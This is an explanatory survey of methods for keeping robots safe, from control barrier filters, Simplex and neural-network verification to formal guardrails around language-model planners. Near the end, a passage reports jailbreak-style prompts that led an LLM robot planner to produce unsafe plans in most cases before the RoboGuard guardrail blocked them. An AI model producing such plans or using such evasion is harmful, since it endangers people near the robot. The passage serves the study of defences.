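A *safety filter* takes the command u₀ from the main controller and finds the command u that minimises (u − u₀)² while satisfying the condition. For a robot with many motors, this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The problem for a rover driving straight at a boulder is simple enough to solve by hand.

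Let d be the distance to the boulder and u the acceleration, so that d′ = −v and v′ = u. The rover must stay 0.5 m away. Ames and colleagues describe a way to construct h, which is to follow an evasive manoeuvre in the model and take the smallest margin along the way. If the manoeuvre is full braking, this gives

h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2b)

The rate of change is h′ = −v − (v/b)·u. Putting this into the condition with α(h) = γh and solving for u gives

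u ≤ b·(γh/v − 1)

The closest permitted command to u₀ is therefore the smaller of u₀ and this limit. With b = 1 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, a rover at 1 m/s whose planner wants to keep that speed (u₀ = 0) gets these commands:

| Distance to the boulder | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.0 m | 1.0 m/s² | 0 |
| 2.0 m | 1.0 m | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −0.5 m/s² | −0.5 m/s² |
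| 1.0 m | 0 | −1.0 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² |

The filter does not change the planner's command at two metres, and it brakes fully only when no other option remains. A smaller γ would make it intervene earlier and more gently.

This calculation treats time as continuous, but a computer updates its commands at intervals. *Can I join you?* (2026) applies a barrier filter to humanoid robots that join a group. A person controls one of the robots remotely. Between updates, the filter holds each acceleration constant and treats that robot as stationary. The paper therefore describes the filter as a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collisions.

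### When no safe command is left

In the braking example, the filter never requires more deceleration than the brakes can deliver, because h includes the braking distance. A different function can lead the filter to require deceleration that the brakes can't produce.

Suppose an engineer starts from the plain margin d − 0.5. Its rate of change is −v, which the brakes do not affect directly, so the engineer has to differentiate a second time. Ames and colleagues describe a standard way of doing this, and with simple constants it gives the limit

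u ≤ (d − 0.5) − 2v

This would keep the rover safe if its brakes had unlimited force. But at 3 m/s and 3.5 m from the boulder, the filter requires u ≤ −3, while the brakes provide only −1, so the quadratic program has no solution. The rover needs 4.5 m to stop, so even if it brakes fully, it hits the boulder at 1.4 m/s.

*Reachability analysis* computes in advance the set of states from which a collision can no longer be avoided. It works backwards from the collisions, as in the game on the slope.

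If a rover can only brake, a collision with a stationary obstacle is unavoidable when d < v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the rover's speed and b is its braking deceleration. With b = 1 m/s², the rover needs at least 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s, 2 m from 2 m/s and 4.5 m from 3 m/s. The set of states in which a collision is unavoidable may be smaller if the rover can also steer, because it can sometimes swerve when it has too little room to brake. The set is larger if the obstacle can move, because the analysis must cover the obstacle's worst move.

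*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* does this for continuous motion. It assigns to each state the best safety margin the robot can still secure,

W(x) = max over all control strategies of (the smallest margin at any future time)

A collision is unavoidable where W is negative. W satisfies a differential equation that computers usually solve on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, a rover moving along a line has two variables, distance and speed, and needs 10⁴ grid points. A model with six variables needs 10¹², and a humanoid has dozens of variables. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that this growth makes the method impractical for systems with many variables.

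An alternative to full reachability analysis is to check a single escape route. The robot has a *backup controller*, such as "brake fully", and a small set of states in which that controller is known to keep it safe, such as standing still. In each cycle, the software simulates the backup manoeuvre for T seconds from the current state. If the simulated robot stays within all limits and ends in the small set, the current state is safe, because at least one escape exists. This check needs no grid, but it is less permissive than full reachability analysis. For example, a rover whose only backup is braking would avoid every state from which it could escape only by steering.

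### Handing control to a simpler program

The *Simplex architecture* applies the same idea to whole controllers. A complex, unverified controller normally drives the robot, a simple, verified safety controller serves as a backup, and a decision module chooses between them. Simplex is decades old, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as the run-time layer of its proposal for systems with learned parts.

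The decision module has to switch while the safety controller can still succeed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the test, in which the module checks whether the safety controller could still keep the system safe if it took over after one more control interval under the complex controller. If so, the complex controller may continue. Otherwise the module switches at once. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore always remains in one.

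For the rover, the safety controller could be full braking. At 1 m/s, with a control interval of 0.05 s and a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², the rover could travel 0.05 m under the complex controller and then need 0.55 m to stop. With the 0.5 m clearance added, the module has to switch to braking at a distance of 1.10 m.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module execute correctly in every cycle. An operating-system crash could stop both.

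The safety controller can also be hard to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced advance verification of this controller with checks at run time. They proved that their architecture is safe even if both controllers sometimes produce unsafe commands, and applied it to groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) uses a related scheme for aircraft flying in formation over cities. Each candidate plan follows the desired route until a switching time, then a backup trajectory.

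A robot can move safely and still do the wrong thing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulated a car that received faulty high-level commands. Monitoring the car's immediate safety was not enough to keep the mission correct, so the researchers added a check on the commands. Similarly, a rover's braking filter would let it drive to the wrong rock as long as it hit nothing on the way.

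### A standard for aircraft

Aviation authorities normally expect developers to show that software is correct by following strict design processes. This is difficult for a neural network, or for a commercial component without available source code. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, offers run-time assurance as an alternative. It names four components around the unassured function:

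- an *input manager*, which handles the data for the others
- a *safety monitor*
- a *switch*
- a *recovery function*, which takes over when the monitor detects a problem

These components must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires, but the function they supervise need not. Developers can therefore update that function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. The 2017 edition covered only unmanned aircraft. The current edition still focuses mainly on them but may also apply to crewed aircraft and ground systems. A human may serve as the complex function or the recovery function.

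F3269 specifies an architecture and a set of requirements, so complying with it does not prove an aircraft is safe. Developers still have to work out the safe boundaries and verify the components, and the standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software.

One example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) is the automatic system that keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground. Such crashes are the leading cause of deaths in the F-16, partly because pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns. When the system predicts a collision, it takes over completely. The paper describes the safety controller as a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up.

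### Trials on a jet and on humanoids

Singletary and colleagues wanted a gentler intervention that would let a pilot fly up to a limit. Their system, Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre and measures how close the aircraft is to states from which that manoeuvre would fail. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup a weight λ that is 0 when the aircraft is well within its limits and rises to 1 as the margin disappears. Guardrails can handle a detailed aircraft model because it does not have to calculate how the margin changes with each state variable.

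The team installed Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, and carried out 14 tests in five flights. The tests covered limits on acceleration, minimum and maximum altitude, the borders of a permitted area, and combinations of these. The pilots tried to break the limits, and Guardrails enforced every one. To the team's knowledge, nobody had flown a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before.

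This is strong evidence that the method can run on a fast aircraft with real sensors and delays, but weaker evidence that it is reliable. Even if the 14 tests were independent, a system that failed 19% of such tests would have a 5% chance of passing all of them.

Humanoids are also harder to keep safe because they have many joints and can hit themselves. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a filter in simulation with a deliberate mismatch between the filter's simplified model and the simulated robot. Without the filter, the left hand ended up more than 5 cm inside the torso, and the feet overlapped by more than 3 cm during sideways steps. With the filter, neither collision occurred.

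Safety systems on real humanoids mainly lack knowledge of the robot's surroundings. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) compares recent systems. One filters an operator's commands to a G1 humanoid but gets obstacle positions from the operator's headset, not the robot. Another enforces constraints on the same robot's learned movements but assumes that the surrounding geometry is known. The system in the electrical-switching study derives its constraints from a depth camera on the robot while a person operates it remotely. It exempts the object the operator has selected so that the robot can get close enough to press a switch.

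### What each method needs to know

| Method | About the robot's motion | About obstacles | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-system proof | equations, with bounds on acceleration, braking and delay | a maximum speed | people have to find the invariants |
| ModelPlex | the proved model and a bound on deviations from it | measured positions and speeds | a model without tolerance causes false alarms |
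| Control barrier function | equations accurate enough to calculate h′, and the limits of the motors | current position, and speed if they move | finding an h that the motors can always obey |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | complete equations and the limits of the motors | their worst possible movement | the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables |
| Simplex | behaviour under the safety controller, and the worst the complex controller can do in one interval | whatever the safety controller's proof assumes | permits only what the safety controller can recover from |

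For a wheeled robot in a building, the proved distance condition is probably the best starting point, because it needs only a few numbers and little computation. It would be too crude for a humanoid reaching into a cabinet, but a barrier filter can correct individual joints in that case. Simplex suits a controller that nobody can analyse, as long as a simple manoeuvre such as braking or levelling the wings is always available.

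With any of these methods, the guarantee can fail if the assumed braking power is too high. If wet ground halves the robot's braking power b from 1 to 0.5 m/s², the distance it needs for passive safety rises from 1.70 m to 3.30 m. Engineers can use the lowest expected braking power in the condition and accept a slower robot, or measure the ground and adjust b as the robot drives.

Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version of their result for robots that can't see in every direction. In this version, the robot is responsible only for obstacles it can see, but it must always be able to stop within the area it has seen. With the same acceleration, braking and delay values as before, a robot that sees 1.25 m along its path may drive at no more than 1.48 m/s.

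## Learned perception and control

A robot that is responsible only for the obstacles it can see still has to recognise them in its sensor data. Many robots use a neural network for this, a function with thousands to billions of numerical parameters. A training program adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules the network follows, so engineers have no readable logic to compare with a requirement.

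They may want to establish three different things:

- that the network has some property, for example that its speed command stays below 1.5 m/s for every input in a given range
- that the robot containing the network has some property, for example that it stops before it reaches an obstacle
- that the network does its job, for example that it recognises every pedestrian

Tools for proving properties of neural networks have become powerful, but a proof about the robot also needs a model of what its camera will show. For pedestrian recognition, nobody even has a formal statement to prove.

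### Proving a property of a network

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two neurons, a and b. Its input x is the rover's sideways distance from the middle of a path, between −1 and 1 metre, and its output y is how much the rover should slow down, in m/s:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b

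The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. Testing can try only some values of x. *Bound propagation* instead passes the whole range through the network:

1. x lies between −1 and 1, so a lies between 0 and 1.
2. −x also lies between −1 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1.
3. y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. The values a and b can't both be 1 because they depend on the same x, but the intervals don't capture that dependence.

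One remedy is to split the range. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then a is 0 and y is again at most 1. The other remedy is to use bounds that still contain x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

which proves the requirement without any splitting. In larger networks these linear bounds also become loose, so the best tools use them first and split only where they have to. Splitting is expensive, since every neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases.

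For years, the standard test for such tools was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The first verification attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes for each.

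Eleven teams entered that competition in July 2026, compared with eight in the 2025 edition that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which two developers built with Claude in two months, came second with 3,108. The winner's results on some of the benchmarks were:

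| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Indoor objects, slightly moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 99 of 100 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
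| Large photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The transformers are small, but their internal operations are hard to bound. The largest network was easier, partly because some of its problems involve changes to only a few pixels. The tools solved 36 traffic-sign problems, all by finding counterexamples, and proved no traffic-sign properties.

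Most of the image problems concern *local robustness*. The verifier takes one photograph, lets every pixel change slightly, and checks whether the network's answer stays the same. For the transformers, each pixel can change by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. In the indoor benchmark, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a driving robot's camera moves between two frames. These proofs are exact, but each covers only very small changes to one picture.

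Making a network more robust also reduces its accuracy. One network in the competition classified 85% of its test photographs correctly, but a verifier could confirm both correctness and robustness for only 60%. Another 14% of its problems were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

Eight verifiers, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, 77 more than the winner could prove. The benchmark contains almost no false properties, so it would not expose a tool that wrongly reports that false properties hold. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

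### From the network to the vehicle

A network's output affects where a vehicle goes, and so which image the network receives next. A small error might correct itself at the next step, or it might steer the vehicle somewhere the network performs worse. A proof about the vehicle's behavior has to account for this feedback.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, did this for an aircraft on a taxiway. Boeing's experimental network TaxiNet looks at a camera image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points. The researchers did not try to model the camera or the network's 24 layers. They proceeded as follows:

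1. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. An error state covers anything more than 8 metres or 35 degrees off.
2. For each true state s, they ran TaxiNet on labelled images and counted how often it gave each estimate y. Call this count C(s, y).
3. They turned the counts into probabilities, P(y | s) = C(s, y) / Σ C(s, y′), where the sum covers all possible estimates y′.
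4. They combined these probabilities with models of the controller and the aircraft's motion, and a probabilistic model checker computed the chance of reaching the error state.

They did this separately for bright and dark images. The table gives the highest probability of an error within 40 steps for an aircraft that starts centred and straight at least 90% of the time:

| Lighting | Probability of error |
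|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One model built from all images together | 30.7% |

Much of the difference comes from TaxiNet's errors when the aircraft was centred and straight in dark images. It gave the correct estimate 499 times, but 621 times it estimated that the aircraft was pointing to one side. A controller that acts on this incorrect estimate steers the aircraft away from the centreline.

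All of these probabilities depend on the images, which came from a dataset that Boeing supplied. The pooled figure of 30.7% would be misleading for an airport that operates only by day or only at night, and none of the figures applies to fog. The model also assumes that each estimate is drawn independently, given the state and the lighting, but a shadow that causes an error in one frame will probably cause another in the next. Watson and colleagues advise taking the error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are highly simplified.

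Another approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates the image for each state, so that a verifier can analyse every part of the loop. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this to a simulated car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. The paper divides all distances up to 60 metres and all speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as verified only if the car stops in time from every state in the cell and for every image that the second network can generate.

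| Images | Verified | Contains a failure | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The best earlier method had left 38% of the grayscale cells unresolved. Nearly all of the unresolved colour cells are ones the team had not yet analysed. Most of the failures have little to do with the network. Even full braking, which slows this car by 7.93 m/s², can't stop it in time from roughly 32% of the starting distances and speeds.

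The proof covers the car with an image-generating network in place of its camera. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely the generated images match simulated frames of 32 × 32 pixels, but no theorem relates them to images from a real camera. Better perception also made verification harder. In about ten GPU-hours, the method verified 120 cells for a network that misjudges distances by 0.38 metres on average, but only 10 for a larger network that misjudges them by 0.17 metres.

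### Why "pedestrian" has no formula

The requirements in these studies concern distances and speeds, which have exact definitions. The requirement "the network reports a pedestrian if and only if the image shows one" is harder to formalise because "the image shows a pedestrian" has no definition in terms of pixels. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images. A formula would have to classify all of them correctly, including images of people in raincoats, people half hidden behind a van, and posters of people. If someone could write such a formula, the robot could run it instead of a trained network.

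Training examples don't fully specify what a perception network should output, because they give the right answer only for particular images. Local robustness doesn't either, because if the network overlooks a pedestrian in one photograph, a robustness proof shows that it also overlooks the pedestrian in every similar photograph.

Engineers can still write a formula about the world, such as G(near → F[0,1] detected), which says that whenever a person is near, the robot detects them within one time unit. Proving that the robot satisfies this formula would require a model of how every possible person appears to the camera in every possible scene, so in practice engineers test the robot against it.

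The gap matters because an executive can only apply its rules to what the detector reports. Suppose the rover must never move while a person is in front of it. Its executive enforces G(detected → ¬moving), and engineers have proved that the executive does this without exception:

| Second | Person in front | Detector's report | Rover | Executive's rule | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | nobody | drives | holds | holds |
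| 2 | yes | person | stands still | holds | holds |
| 3 | yes | nobody | drives | holds | violated |

In the third second, the rover drives at a person while every component except the detector works as specified.

### What a 1% miss rate means

Suppose the detector misses 1% of people per frame and the camera takes ten frames per second. A person comes into view one second before the rover has to brake, so the detector has ten chances. If the misses are independent, the probability that it fails every time is

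0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

which no fleet of rovers would ever experience. But misses are rarely independent, because consecutive frames show the same person in the same clothes and the same light. Suppose instead that after a miss, the next frame is also a miss with probability 0.9. The overall rate can still be 1%, but the probability of ten misses in a row is now

0.01 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39%

or about one encounter in 260. In the extreme case, the detector never sees one person in a hundred and always sees the others. The probability is then 1%.

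Correlation has the opposite effect on a rover that is already waiting for someone to move away. If it drives off as soon as one frame shows nobody, a single miss is enough to cause an accident. Over ten seconds, or 100 frames, independent misses make this likely:

| How misses occur | All 10 frames missed | At least 1 of 100 frames missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10⁻²⁰ | 63% |
| 90% chance that a miss repeats | 0.39% | 10% |
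| Always for the same people | 1% | 1% |

Requiring ten clear frames before the robot drives off would remove nearly all of the danger from independent misses, but it would not protect a person the detector misses in every frame.

All three detectors have the same accuracy per frame, so an engineer can't use that figure to determine which one the robot has. Engineers need the miss rate per encounter, which takes far more data to establish. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one encounter in 10,000, they need about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. A second sensor helps, but multiplying the two miss rates again assumes independence, and heavy rain can blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

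### Bounding the error with conformal prediction

Engineers who lack a proof that the network is right can try to bound its error. *Conformal prediction* derives such a bound from past errors. Suppose engineers run the network on 99 images with known distances to an obstacle, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the 90th, which might be 0.4 metres. If a new image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. The probability that it is at most 0.4 metres is therefore at least 90%.

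For n images and an accepted failure probability α, the bound is the error at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. The method works for any network, however large. The rover's monitor can use 0.4 metres as the sensor error e in its braking threshold.

The argument requires the old and new images to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Images taken in summer are not exchangeable with images from a winter mission. A change to the controller can also break the assumption by taking the robot to places the calibration images do not show.

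Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all images. If a fifth of the images are dark, the bound could hold for every bright image and only half of the dark ones. The guarantee also applies to only one image at a time. To keep the total risk over 100 frames at 1%, engineers can set α to 0.0001 for each frame, but then they need at least 9,999 calibration images. Or they can record the largest error in each of 99 complete runs and use the 90th smallest as the bound. That bound covers a whole new run with probability 90%, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

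*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the robot's states into regions, each with its own bound, to address the problem of averages. This also makes the safety analysis less conservative, because a single bound would have to cover the worst region's errors everywhere. The method provided bounds for the closed-loop analysis of a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner.

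*VISION-SLS* (2026) uses a calibrated error bound to plan a route and compute a controller together, so the robot can favor places where its perception is more accurate. In a test with a small racing car, it achieved 100% safety, compared with 93% for an earlier method. Its strict safety guarantee holds only if the error bound is valid.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

An *out-of-distribution monitor* checks whether the current image resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the robot stops using the network's output and slows down, halts or calls an operator. Such a monitor could have warned the taxiing aircraft when the light faded, provided that TaxiNet's training data contained only bright images.

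The monitor can detect a network failure only if the image looks unusual, and many images on which the network fails do not. For example, an image of a person in a grey coat in front of a grey wall can closely resemble thousands of training images of empty walls. False alarms are also a nuisance. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames, it interrupts a robot that processes ten frames per second once every ten seconds on average.

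A monitor can also look for signs of trouble inside the network. An earlier study of TaxiNet, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), extracted rules from the network and used them as run-time guards. Such rules reflect how the network behaved on the data used to extract them, so they too are less reliable on unfamiliar images.

### Safety filters around vision-language-action policies

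A *vision-language-action policy* is a network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the banana" directly into movement commands. It has no separate detector or planner whose output an executive could check. Engineers can still check the commands with a barrier filter that changes each one as little as possible.

Two studies from 2026 placed such filters around the same policy, π₀.₅, and tested them on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects among obstacles. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) maps occupied space with depth sensors and keeps the whole arm, along with any object it holds, out of that space. The study compares this method with VLSA, a 2025 filter that keeps only the gripper away from one obstacle. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, which treats everything as an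 obstacle except the object the policy is reaching for. KNOWS identifies that object from the policy's internal attention signals and tracks all objects at every step. The filter it is compared with, like VLSA, locates the obstacle once at the start.

| Study and obstacles | Filter | Task completed | Collision | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues, static | none | 49.1% | 76.9% | 18.3% |
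| | VLSA | 68.1% | 27.0% | 54.4% |
| | VLPSA | 55.5% | 8.8% | 52.1% |
| Park and colleagues, static | none | 56.4% | 82.3% | 15.8% |
| | fixed at the start | 70.4% | 20.8% | 59.4% |
| | KNOWS | 69.3% | 27.4% | 56.8% |
| Park and colleagues, moving | none | 69.4% | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| | fixed at the start | 63.5% | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| | KNOWS | 69.1% | 26.9% | 55.8% |

Park and colleagues' figures are averages over four groups of tasks. The two studies count collisions differently, so only rows from the same study can be compared.

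Every filter roughly tripled the share of tasks completed without a collision, except the fixed filter when obstacles moved, since it kept the robot away from where the obstacle had been. Filtering also often helped the policy finish its task, because a collision can knock the target over or block the way.

VLPSA caused a third as many collisions as VLSA but completed fewer tasks. In one group of tasks, it reduced the policy's success rate from 49.5% to 39.0% while cutting collisions from 73.2% to 5.8%. Typically, the filter pushed the arm off its path, and the policy kept reaching for something the filter kept it from touching. The policy plans only a short way ahead, so it doesn't find a way round.

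In theory, VLPSA should prevent all collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues trace the collisions that still occurred to obstacles the sensors did not detect, objects that slipped in the gripper, and flaws in the simulator's contact physics. Without protection for the held object, the collision rate rose from 8.8% to 23.3%.

The filter also ran on a real arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. The policy had learned from 430 demonstrations without obstacles to put a banana into a bowl. It completed the task twice in a continuous trial while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. This shows that the filter can keep up with moving obstacles on real hardware, but two successes are too few to estimate reliably how often it would fail.

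VLPSA mostly avoids the need to define a pedestrian, because its map records whether space is occupied, not what occupies it. But the system has to identify objects when the robot needs to touch them. It finds the banana and the bowl with a learned detector and removes them from the map so that the arm can reach them. If the detector mistook a hand for the banana, the filter would no longer protect the hand.

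Other filters depend on learned perception throughout. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains filters that follow a constraint stated in words. Versions given the true positions of objects completed more tasks than versions that worked from images, with a similar or lower collision rate. The image-based versions still had many collisions in grabbing and wiping tasks. Much of the remaining risk therefore seems to come from perception rather than from how the filters correct commands.

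### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, requires third-party assessment of some safety components that use machine learning. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that require this assessment, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* adds that this category also covers machines with such a system built in.

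A learned person detector that stops a robot arm is a likely candidate because it performs a safety function. A policy that only moves the arm probably is not, as long as something else keeps people safe. The Law Society reads "self-evolving" as covering AI-based safety systems in general, but a manufacturer might argue that the term excludes networks whose parameters are fixed after training.

Without Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, a detector of this kind would also have come under the technical requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, possibly with a second assessment. The 2026 regulation moves those requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them through a delegated act. Until it does, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. The Machinery Regulation's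 own health and safety requirements apply in full from January 2027.

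## Language-model planners behind formal rules

A language model used as a planner turns a command such as "tidy the bench" into a list of named actions, and a checker can compare each action with written rules before an executive runs it. This makes the model easier to supervise than a vision-language-action policy, which turns images directly into movements and leaves an executive little to check except those movements.

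### One command in a laboratory

Suppose somebody tells a laboratory robot, "Empty the flask into the waste bottle." The flask holds hydrochloric acid and the bottle already contains bleach. Mixing the two releases chlorine, a toxic gas. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, give a rule against this mixture, which their system stores as six fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | chemical incompatibility |
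| Substances | hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite (bleach) |
| Actions | pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | high |
| Response | block |

If a language-model planner works behind this rule, the command goes through the following steps:

1. The planner proposes `pick_up(flask)`, `move_to(bottle)`, `pour(flask, bottle)` and `put_down(flask)`.
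2. The checker looks for rules that apply to each action. It finds none for the first two, so they pass.
3. The rule applies to `pour`. The checker looks up both containers in its record of the laboratory and finds acid in one and bleach in the other.
4. The condition is false, so the checker blocks the action and the executive never sends it to the arm.
5. The planner receives the reason and proposes a different bottle, or the robot asks a person. Any new plan goes through the same check.

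A checker that examines a whole plan before it runs must track what each action changes. If a plan pours bleach and then acid into an empty bottle, each pour is harmless when checked against the empty bottle. The checker finds the fault only if it records that the first pour leaves bleach in the bottle.

### What is old and what is new

Much of the design for putting formal rules behind a language-model planner comes from older robot executives. Each rule works like a PLEXIL precondition and sits below the planner, as R2C's constraints do. The system in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) already enforced temporal-logic constraints on robots with language-model planners.

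Nobody can list everything that people will ask of a household robot, whereas R2C's designers could list all twelve states of their camera example. Whether a request is safe can also depend on the situation. *RoboSafe* (2025) gives the example of a microwave, which the robot should not turn on if there is a metal fork inside. Developers therefore have a language model write some of the rules, sometimes while the robot is working.

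RoboSafe's model looks for three kinds of rule about the order of actions. The system runs them as Python code, but each has a close counterpart in temporal logic:

- *Prerequisite*: the fork must come out before the microwave goes on, or ¬microwaveon W forkout.
- *Obligation*: the stove must go off within two steps of going on, or G(stoveon → F[0,2] stoveoff).
- *Adjacency*: one action must directly follow another, or G(a → X b).

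If the plan omits an action that a rule requires, RoboSafe inserts the action and then resumes the plan. In simulated homes, it reduced risky actions by 36.8% compared with leading alternatives.

### Writing rules for the robot's surroundings

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, designed for robots whose users may try to make them cause harm. RoboGuard has three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. An automaton cannot directly check a rule such as "do not physically harm anyone", so RoboGuard works in two stages.

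In the first stage, a second language model reads the general rules, a list of the robot's functions and a map of the regions and objects the robot has found. It writes out its reasoning and then produces formulas about specific places. If the map shows a person in region 3, it might write G ¬goto(region3). In the second stage, an ordinary program combines the formulas, converts them to an automaton and runs the plan through it. If the automaton accepts the plan, the robot receives all of it. Otherwise, the robot receives the safety formula.

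Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always complies with the formulas, whatever the planner proposes. The remaining failures came from the first stage, which the proof does not cover. Some situations, for instance, required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

The test used 70 harmful requests in three types of simulated environment. The planner, based on GPT-4o, refused nearly all of them when they were stated plainly. With prompts designed to get around its refusals, it produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of cases, and RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%. The rate was 2.5% when the attacker could adapt the prompts to RoboGuard's responses, and 5.2% when the attacker could also see its internal state. RoboGuard still let all ten safe tasks through. Without the written reasoning, the failure rate in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

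On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests. This is encouraging, but a guard that failed on 8% of harmful requests would still have a 5% chance of stopping all 35.

### Refusing a command or asking about it

SafeGate, presented in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), starts by checking the command, whereas RoboGuard checks the plan. SafeGate uses a language model to look for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the available information about the person served. At each level, the model considers physical, psychological and operational hazards, as well as dangers that the result may create later. It also lists missing information.

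SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template that the researchers wrote, drawing on a safety standard for personal care robots. Fixed rules make the decision:

- It *rejects* the command if a severe hazard is unpreventable, as with throwing a knife at somebody.
- It *defers* if a hazard has no template or if critical information is missing. "Bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" leaves open what the bottle contains.
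- Otherwise it *authorises* the command and compiles the matching templates into a contract.

A contract has three parts. For a robot that carries hot coffee, an *invariant* could require the cup to stay upright in every state. A *guard*, which is a precondition for one type of action, could require the recipient to be seated before the handover. An *abort condition* could stop the robot if somebody comes within 30 cm of its moving arm. SafeGate simulates the plan's effects symbolically and uses the constraint solver Z3 to check the contract. If the planner cannot repair a faulty plan within a fixed number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the command. During execution it checks the contract again around every action, and any violation halts the robot permanently.

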